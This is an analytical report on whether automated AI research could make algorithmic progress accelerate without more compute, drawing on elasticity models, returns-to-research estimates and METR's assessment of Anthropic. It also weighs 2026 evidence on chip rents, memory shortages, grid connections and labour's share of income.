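Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep getting faster with no growth in compute, staff or any other outside input. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. It depends on two effects, which they measure as elasticities. An elasticity here is simply the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%, and it shouldn't be confused with the elasticity of *substitution*. Progress accelerates by itself if

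$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} \;+\; \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A} \;>\; 1$$

where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $\dot A$ is the amount by which it improves each year, and $C$ is the capability of AI.

The first term is the direct effect of past progress on new progress. Past discoveries can make new ones easier by providing tools, or harder by using up the easy ideas. The second term is the indirect effect, through AI. It is the amount that better algorithms raise capability ($\varepsilon_{C,A}$) times the amount that greater capability raises the yearly improvement in algorithms ($\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}$).

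Suppose the direct effect is 0.4. Suppose also that making algorithms 1% more efficient makes AI 0.5% more capable, and that each 1% gain in capability adds 0.8% to the yearly improvement. The effect through AI is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the total is 0.8. If AI became twice as useful for research, the effect through AI would double to 0.8 and the total would be 1.2. The table shows each case if efficiency initially grows by 50% a year.

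| Total effect | Growth at the start | After efficiency doubles once | After ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50% | 44% | 12.5% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 50% | 57% | 200% |

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate rises only if the yearly improvement grows by a larger percentage than efficiency does. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more research.

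A total above 1 may not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, training would still cost $50 million. Some processes also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider temporary "growth spurts" likely.

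### How strong is the loop now?

To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on the common scale for AI tests that Anson Ho and colleagues developed in 2025. They rearrange the condition into three factors:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research gain per index point} \times 6.5 > 1$$

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has also tripled each year, because the leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. This makes the return about 1.

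The figure of 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. It implies that gaining one more point on the index takes roughly 15% more effective compute. If the supply of chips stands still, all of that increase has to come from better algorithms, so progress can accelerate by itself only if a model that is one point better makes research at least 15% more productive.

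Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI sped up engineering at all. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages about 9% per point ($4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$). An average of 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

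Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, bases his estimate on the amount of code produced instead of on opinions. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. A doubling over the same 16 points would be an increase of only about 4% per point.

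However, Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, so an average over 16 points can be much lower than the gain per point from the latest models. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency has been growing. Changing only that rate gives very different thresholds.

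| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 3-fold (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold (Anson Ho's best guess for all training) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the sixfold estimate, AI would already be roughly at the threshold, and with the tenfold estimate it would be past it. The calibration is useful for seeing which numbers matter, but is only weak evidence that the loop can't yet sustain itself.

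### Do experiments need more chips?

Even with a fixed number of chips, AI companies would have plenty of AI labor for research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If 500,000 tokens equal a researcher's daily work, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models, and that OpenAI stopped serving customers.

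But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what would happen if AI could do everything a human researcher does while the number of chips stayed the same. The outcome depends on how easily research labour and compute for experiments can replace each other (their elasticity of substitution).

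If the elasticity is above 1, careful thought can replace experiments, and progress can accelerate as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if the direct effect of past progress were above 1 by itself. In that case, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

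If the elasticity is only slightly below 1, the ceiling could still leave room for a large speed-up.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies changed their mix of compute and labour as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. Their first model gives an elasticity of about 2.6, which means compute and labour are strong substitutes.

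The second model assumes that an experiment is useful only if it is close in size to the newest models, or at least a fixed fraction of their size, so it counts experiments instead of calculations. The estimated elasticity is −0.1, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements, so adding researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

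The same data can support opposite answers, as in the example of a hypothetical company. Between two dates, the price of a calculation falls to a tenth of what it was, but the newest models need 100 times as many calculations.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on research staff | $10 million | $10 million |
| Spending on compute for experiments | $10 million | $100 million |
| Calculations bought (earlier = 1) | 1 | 100 |
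| Cost of one full-size experiment | $1 million | $10 million |
| Full-size experiments | 10 | 10 |

The company bought 100 times as many calculations after their price fell to a tenth, which looks like easy substitution, with an elasticity of 2. But counted in experiments, it bought the same number as before, even though each one cost ten times as much. By that measure, computing power looks like something the company couldn't do without, with an elasticity of zero.

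The second result also depends heavily on an assumption about missing data. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the compute used for training. This fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, regardless of prices. The true ratio doesn't have to be a third, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong. The staff numbers are also rough, because they include people in operations and product jobs.

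The answer depends on whether small experiments reliably predict what works at large scale. Researchers already extrapolate from small training runs to much larger ones, and AI might find better ways to do it. But the advantage of transformers over older networks grew with scale, so a test on tiny models would have greatly understated it.

Companies could also measure the elasticity directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI labour to keep the cost down. Asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper. If the two inputs have equal weight, doubling the researchers alone would raise research output by about 47% under Whitfill and Wu's first estimate but would not raise it at all under their second.

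### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Even if experiments didn't slow research down and AI did all the research, good ideas would still become harder to find. The *returns to research effort*, $r$, determine whether a growing AI workforce can make up for that. Roughly, $r$ is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles.

With fully automated research, doubling software quality also doubles the effective workforce, because the same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. If $r$ is 1.4, each doubling of research effort brings 1.4 doublings of quality, which is more than enough to double effort again, so progress speeds up. If $r$ is 0.7, progress slows down.

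Chan and colleagues express this as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

where $A$ is software quality and $E$ is research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ shows how much a bigger workforce helps, and $\beta$ shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, $E$ grows in proportion to $A$. The growth rate of $A$ then rises if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, which is the same as saying that $r$ is above 1.

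Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated $r$ from the history of three fields of AI research, and Chan and colleagues report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. The table shows estimates for two of the three fields and an earlier estimate for computer chess. The figures are from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|
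| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Language models are the most relevant field, and theirs is the only range in the table that lies entirely above 1.

To see how fast progress might become, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results, which gives a $\lambda$ of 1.40 and a $\beta$ of 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

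But a $\lambda$ of 1.40 looks too high. It implies that twice as many researchers would make 2.6 times as much progress, even though researchers often duplicate each other's work. Whitfill and Wu don't allow $\lambda$ to exceed 1. Lowering it to 1 makes little difference on its own, because if $r$ stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

An error in $r$ itself would matter more, and there are good reasons to think the estimates are too high. Compute grew rapidly in the years they cover, so some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill attribute to research may have been possible only because researchers had more and more chips. If so, the same effort would have achieved less with a fixed supply. The estimates also track how efficiently developers *train* models, while the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently they can *run* them, and nobody knows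 whether the returns to research are similar for both.

Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field, which could bias their estimate of $r$ in either direction. If people in neighbouring fields also contributed and their numbers grew faster, true effort grew faster than the count, and the true $r$ is lower than they estimated.

The estimates could also be too low. Most of them leave out improvements made after the main training run and the possibility that one brilliant AI researcher could do work that no number of mediocre ones could. In the long run, $r$ has to fall below 1 because of physical limits on computation, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

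### More AI researchers or better ones?

Tadepalli builds a model around this difference between quantity and quality. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If research effort were a single quantity, a large enough group of students could do so.

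The alternative is to separate efficiency from capability. *Efficiency*, in Tadepalli's sense, is how much research AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can handle, and *capability* is the share of research tasks it can handle. Improving efficiency is like adding AI researchers, but if nothing else improves, they end up waiting for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more tasks. Progress can accelerate by itself only if both improve fast enough, so a system that could do every research task wouldn't be enough if it took too much compute to run.

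Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's *time horizon*, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates, from how long people took on 96 of METR's tasks, that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people still had to do 10% of the work, for example, one doubling would leave 4% and the next 1.6%. The calculation assumes that compute is fixed, so it counts only the part of the horizon's growth that came from software, which is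 about 46%.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 | | | 49% |

The simulations draw each input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times. Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the weaker of the two is more reliable, since it holds in 80% of the draws. Better data on efficiency would help most, because none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

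The capability figure depends on a pattern in METR's software and research tasks also holding for much longer projects. If long projects make up more of AI research than the pattern implies, people will be needed for longer. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't show whether the shortage Whitfill and Wu studied would stop the loop first.

### What if AI also brings in more chips?

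The discussion so far has assumed a fixed number of chips, but better AI can also help a company get more of them. A company with a better model earns more or attracts more investment, which pays for more chips. AI can also help engineers design better chips. Cunningham and colleagues draw on *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues that gives a general condition for several such feedback loops running together.

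Two feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth alone can accelerate it together. Suppose making either software or hardware 1% better raises the yearly improvement in that one by 0.7% and in the other by 0.4%. If only software gets 1% better, its yearly improvement rises by just 0.7%, so its growth rate falls. If both get 1% better, the yearly improvement in each rises by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1%, so both growth rates rise.

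Davidson and his co-authors also find that an explosion doesn't require full automation. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause one even though some tasks are hard to automate. Tadepalli's model gives a similar result for software alone. In the model, people always do some of the research, but their share can shrink fast enough for progress to keep accelerating.

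Estimating the combined condition would require five more elasticities, including how much an improvement in AI raises economic output, for which there is little direct evidence. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. But the loop can operate without growth in the whole economy, since a single company can buy more chips with its own revenue, as AI companies already do.

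### What has happened at Anthropic?

The most detailed evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and conducting about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free tokens.

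METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

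The figure is only 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR's best guess is that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but it calls this estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. The arrival of reasoning models, an obvious alternative explanation, can't easily account for a further speed-up after October 2025, because the first ones appeared in 2024, within METR's comparison period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did attribute acceleration to those models, having found strong evidence of it on three of four measures of capability.

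According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. But compute still kept growing, so METR's finding doesn't show that progress would speed up with a fixed supply of chips.

Suppose compute and better methods each supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress, roughly in line with recent estimates for the industry. If the overall pace doubled and compute contributed as much as before, the contribution from methods must have tripled, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old overall pace. If compute had then stopped growing and methods had kept improving at the new rate, progress would still have been 1.5 times as fast as it used to be. If the overall pace had instead risen to 1.4 times its old level, the lower estimate, progress without compute growth would have slowed slightly,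 to 0.9 times the old pace.

However, methods might not have kept improving at that rate, since many work best with more compute and researchers need chips to test them. The finding is still evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Whitfill and Wu's second model, in which extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments. It doesn't rule that reading out, because METR's statement is about training compute, and Anthropic could have increased its compute for experiments much faster.

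The gain per index point may be rising. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. At Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% per point, productivity doubles in about five points, so the gain would exceed the threshold if the newer model scores less than five points above Mythos 5. But the 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people who complete their own tasks 12 times as fast don't necessarily produce 12 times as much research.

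Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap". He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions, without saying which. According to the statement, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

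METR said it had seen no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. So readers can't tell whether METR examined what would happen with a fixed supply of chips, or only found that Anthropic had enough of them. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

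The speed-up may also apply only to some kinds of work. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR warned that it might be confined to tasks a computer can grade, and not extend to "messy" ones that are harder to define. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. The loop needs AI to get better only at AI research, much of which involves raising a measurable score. AI could improve very quickly at that without improving any faster than before at running a project or dealing with a difficult client.

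## Are chips and electricity becoming the limit now?

Chips were scarce for most buyers in 2026, regardless of Anthropic's supply. Growiec's framework predicts this scarcity as AI takes over thinking, because income goes to whichever input is in short supply. In his 2026 slides, he expects income to go first to digital software, including AI, and then to compute and robots once human work no longer matters in production.

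If compute is becoming the scarce input, four things should be visible:

- rents for AI chips hold steady or rise, even as the chips age;
- the companies that make chips earn unusually high profits;
- buyers wait in line for components and electricity;
- labour's share of national income falls.

An ordinary investment boom could also produce all four, so it matters how long they last.

### Rents and profits

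Renting an H100 chip cost just under $2 an hour at the start of 2026 and nearly $3 by August, according to 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). In October, Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised its hourly price from $3.85 to $4.50 for the H100 and from $7.85 to $9.50 for the newer B300, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

Chip rents normally fall as newer chips arrive. But even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in October than in January, according to data from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

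The increase looks smaller over a longer period. H100 rental prices fell by about 23% early in the year before they recovered, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). That article puts the rise since January at 54%, while Asianet Newsable gives 35% from the same data provider. The price of $3 an hour is still below the $3.44 that *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives for 2024, so although chips became scarcer during 2026, they were not clearly scarcer than two years earlier.

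Rents also rose in China. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* lists an H100 server for sale at 3.4 million yuan and a top rent of 85,000 yuan a month. At that rent, the owner would need 40 months to recover the price, before paying for electricity. (SMM cautions that a single quote can't represent the whole market.)

The evidence on profits is stronger. Samsung's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 passed 100 trillion won (about $75 billion), up 783% from a year earlier. The Russian outlet CNews (2026) attributes the record profit to demand for memory chips. Operating profit at Samsung's Korean rival SK Hynix rose 632%, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026).

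Worldwide revenue from DRAM, the working memory of computers, rose 369% in a year, mostly because of higher prices. Shipments rose only about 4% (TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*), so revenue per unit rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level, though some of that increase may reflect a shift to more expensive kinds of memory.

Samsung's profit for the quarter was nearly three times the combined *revenue* of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which are losing money. So far, hardware makers are getting more of the income than AI makers, the reverse of Growiec's order, while human work still matters a great deal. Some of this fits the framework, since AI needs compute to run. But we can't tell from the profits alone whether Growiec's explanation is right or whether this is a boom in which demand grew faster than anyone could build factories.

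### How quickly can chip supply catch up?

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, and in 2026 nearly all of their main AI chips were moving to the same 3-nanometre manufacturing process. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that TSMC won't fully meet demand for at least two years. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC was slow to expand, and its investment didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC was still short of both 3-nanometre and newer 2-nanometre capacity in September 2026.

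A new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation, but existing factories can switch to making AI chips sooner. SemiAnalysis expects AI's share of 3-nanometre output to rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. That would allow over 40% more AI chips even if the factories made no more wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, but phone makers would get fewer chips. A gain that large couldn't be repeated, because only 14% of output would be left to switch to AI.

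A finished processor then needs *packaging*, which joins it to its memory. In July, TSMC's chief executive called capacity for the company's main packaging method, CoWoS, "extremely tight", according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. This shortage could ease fairly soon. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives industry estimates of 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports that the equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. But newer chips occupy the testing equipment for longer. Nvidia's Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as the generation before it, and its successor, Rubin, may take up to seven times as long.

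Memory will probably stay scarce for longer. AI chips use *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that feed data to a processor very quickly. Each gigabyte takes about three times as much factory capacity to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. The leading AI systems had less than 150 gigabytes of this memory each in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027, according to the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). The report cites an estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027.

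Forecasts of when the memory shortage will end keep getting later. In April the IEA expected it to last at least until late 2027. By October Samsung had sold all its 2027 output of HBM4, its current generation of high-bandwidth memory, and expected supply to remain limited in 2028. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed capacity until 2030, when it is due to open a new $13 billion plant.

Memory makers benefit if customers believe these forecasts, because worried customers sign long contracts. Still, customers are committing money based on the same belief. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) reports agreements lasting three to five years.

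### Is there enough electricity?

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, just over 1.5% of the world's total. In its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, the IEA projects 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three-quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026)). That is growth of nearly 16% a year, close to the 17% recorded in 2025. The IEA says it would have projected more if chip packaging, memory and power equipment were easier to get.

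The world can generate this much electricity, but getting it to a particular site is harder. In many places a new grid connection takes five to ten years, while a large data centre can be built in as little as one. In Texas, large users, mostly data centres, had asked for 63 gigawatts of connections by December 2024 and more than 230 gigawatts by January 2026. The state has never used more than 85 gigawatts at one time.

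Connection queues exaggerate the shortage, because developers may apply for projects they never build. Grids also have spare capacity that their rules don't let anyone use. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026), the world's data centres have a capacity of 120 gigawatts, but they use 485 terawatt-hours a year, an average of only 55 gigawatts. If a data centre agrees to use less power during the few periods when the grid is strained, the grid operator may be able to connect it years earlier. The IEA estimates that better equipment and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting worldwide, a total that includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries, according to the news agency WAM (2026).

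Developers can also generate their own power. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas generation at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. To make this power reliable, developers have to build 30 to 70% more generating capacity than they need, and gas turbines are scarce too.

The table shows how long each shortage could last. For electrical equipment and grid connections, the date in the last column is December 2026 plus the usual wait.

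| Input | Time to add capacity | When supply could improve |
|---|---|---|
| Chip packaging | 7 to 9 months for equipment | 2027 |
| Advanced chips | About 2 years for a factory | 2028 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 2 years for a factory | After 2028, perhaps 2030 |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years | 2028 to 2029 |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years | 2031 |
| Grid connections | 5 to 10 years in many places | 2031 to 2036 |

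Even with these delays, computing capacity can keep growing quickly. In April the IEA projected that electricity use by AI-focused data centres would roughly triple between 2025 and 2030, which is about 25% growth a year. Leading AI chips also do 30 to 40% more calculations per unit of electricity each year. Together that gives

$$1.25 \times 1.35 \approx 1.7$$

or about 1.7 times as much computation each year. The same method gives a doubling in 2025, when electricity use by these data centres rose 50%. (It probably understates both years, because other estimates have the stock of AI chips growing 3.3-fold a year.) If the IEA is right, compute will go through about a quarter fewer doublings a year than it did in 2025. That would slow AI down, but it is very different from the fixed supply of chips that researchers assume when they ask whether software could improve by itself.

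### Do better methods relieve the shortage?

The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year because of better software and chips. A data centre can therefore do far more of the same work with its existing equipment.

But people also move on to more demanding tasks. The IEA's illustrative figures range from about 0.05 watt-hours for a text answer from a medium-sized model to 50 watt-hours for a task in which an agent reasons through several steps. Moving from the text answer to the agent task uses about 1,000 times as much electricity, which cancels out three years of tenfold annual improvements.

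Efficiency eases a chip shortage only if use grows by a smaller factor than the computing needed per task falls. If each task needs a tenth as much computing, demand for chips halves when people run five times as many tasks and doubles when they run 20 times as many. The second outcome is an example of the *Jevons paradox*, in which using a resource more efficiently raises its total consumption. Rising chip rents in 2026 suggest that demand for AI grew faster than efficiency and the supply of chips combined, though this may not continue.

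Many firms have more basic problems using AI, which cheaper chips would do little to solve. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier to using more AI. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) also lists scattered data and worries about privacy and security.

Chips can limit AI developers while skills and organisation limit most of their potential customers. If thousands of slow adopters suddenly became ready to use AI, they would compete for the same chips, and the price of renting them would rise further. Slow adoption is good evidence that compute isn't yet the limit on the whole economy, but it may also hide how scarce compute would be if adoption were faster.

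### Why did chip shares fall?

24/7 Wall St. reported in December 2026 that the PHLX index of chip stocks had fallen by a quarter over October and November. A fund of companies that rent out AI computing was down more than 43% for the year by the time of the IEA's November report, even though rents had risen.

Share prices can fall even during a severe chip shortage, because they depend on the profits investors expect for many years ahead. Suppose a chip maker earns $30 a share each year during a shortage and $10 in a normal year. If investors expect five years of shortage followed by five normal years, they expect $200 a share over the decade. If they decide that the shortage will last only two and a half years, they expect $150, a quarter less, even though today's market has not changed. The fall does suggest that investors have become less confident that the high profits will last.

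Companies that rent out computing can also struggle to repay what they borrowed to buy chips, even when they charge more for each one.

Money could become the limit. The IEA estimates that the data centres it expects between 2026 and 2030 will cost $3.9 trillion, more than AI companies can pay from their own funds. If lenders pulled out, chip orders would fall and the shortage could end without new factories.

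### What do the US figures show?

US nonfarm businesses produced 2.1% more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years. International Business Times reported in December that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, and that 2026 is on course to be the first year their share falls below half since records began in 1929.

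Productivity growth of 2.1% shows that the US economy has not yet reached the stage where Growiec expects compute to determine how fast it grows, since Growiec and colleagues expect growth to be roughly ten times faster by then. This doesn't refute the prediction, which applies only after machines can do every essential step. The 2.1% figure is consistent with a chip shortage holding AI back, slow adoption by firms, or AI being less useful than its makers believe.

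The labour share fits the prediction better, but it was falling long before chips became scarce, and partial automation or growing market power would also lower it.

The measure also leaves out what self-employed people earn. Gross income includes the money that firms need to replace worn-out equipment, and AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the five large technology firms will need about $1.7 trillion of equipment, which will lose a quarter of its value each year. If all of it were in the United States, the annual replacement cost would be about 1.3% of GDP. This would lower labour's measured share even if the owners made no profit.

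The US figure misses some of the income from scarce hardware. Profits that Samsung and SK Hynix earn in Korea count as Korean income, and those that TSMC earns in Taiwan count as Taiwanese income. US national accounts therefore include profits from Nvidia and the cloud companies but leave out those Korean memory profits, which have risen a lot.

Three changes together would be hard to explain without something like Growiec's mechanism: growth in output per hour speeds up sharply, labour's share of income keeps falling, and the lost share goes to owners of computing equipment as income beyond what they need to replace the equipment. So far, only labour's share has clearly moved in the predicted direction.

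### A shortage or a lasting bottleneck?

In a temporary shortage, prices rise far above the cost of production until new factories open, and then they fall. Memory makers have been through this cycle many times, often ending with too many factories and heavy losses. Chips could be a lasting bottleneck for the economy even if they sold for little more than they cost to make, as long as each additional chip allowed more output and buyers kept spending a large part of their income on them.

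Samsung's profit of more than half its revenue shows that memory is very scarce in 2026, but margins that high give every manufacturer a reason to build more capacity. They are therefore better evidence of a temporary shortage than of a lasting bottleneck. Evidence of a lasting bottleneck would be spending on compute that keeps rising as a share of the economy after margins return to normal.

A series of temporary shortages could still last a long time. Suppose the industry could package enough chips for 30 gigawatts of new servers a year, make enough memory for 25, and find power for 20. It could run only 20 gigawatts of new servers, even if it doubled the supply of memory. The IEA described packaging as a constraint in 2025 and found that memory had become one by early 2026. Grid connections take the longest to build, so they may well be next. The IEA expects physical constraints to loosen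 after 2030, although it considers demand that far ahead very uncertain.

Physics sets a more permanent limit. By *Landauer's principle*, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. An H100 at full speed uses about 700 watts, or roughly $3.5 \times 10^{-13}$ joules per operation. If an operation erases about a thousand bits, which is only a rough guess, the chip uses around 100,000 times this minimum. If efficiency improved by 35% a year, closing the gap would take nearly 40 years.

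Real chips will probably stop improving well before they reach Landauer's limit. Transistors need far more energy than that minimum to work reliably, and moving data between processors and memory takes a growing share of the power. The IEA notes that efficiency gains are already slowing as transistors become harder to shrink. In principle, computers that avoid erasing information could get below the limit, but nobody has built a practical one for AI. Growiec's slides also include the possibility that a new kind of programmable hardware gradually replaces today's chips. Growth would then depend on how fast people or machines could build the new hardware.

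Once efficiency stops improving, more computation requires more energy. Data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity today, and the IEA projects that their use will double in the five years to 2030. If it kept doubling every five years, data centres would need nearly all of today's supply in 30 years. Long before then, the growth of computing would depend on how fast the world could build power stations.
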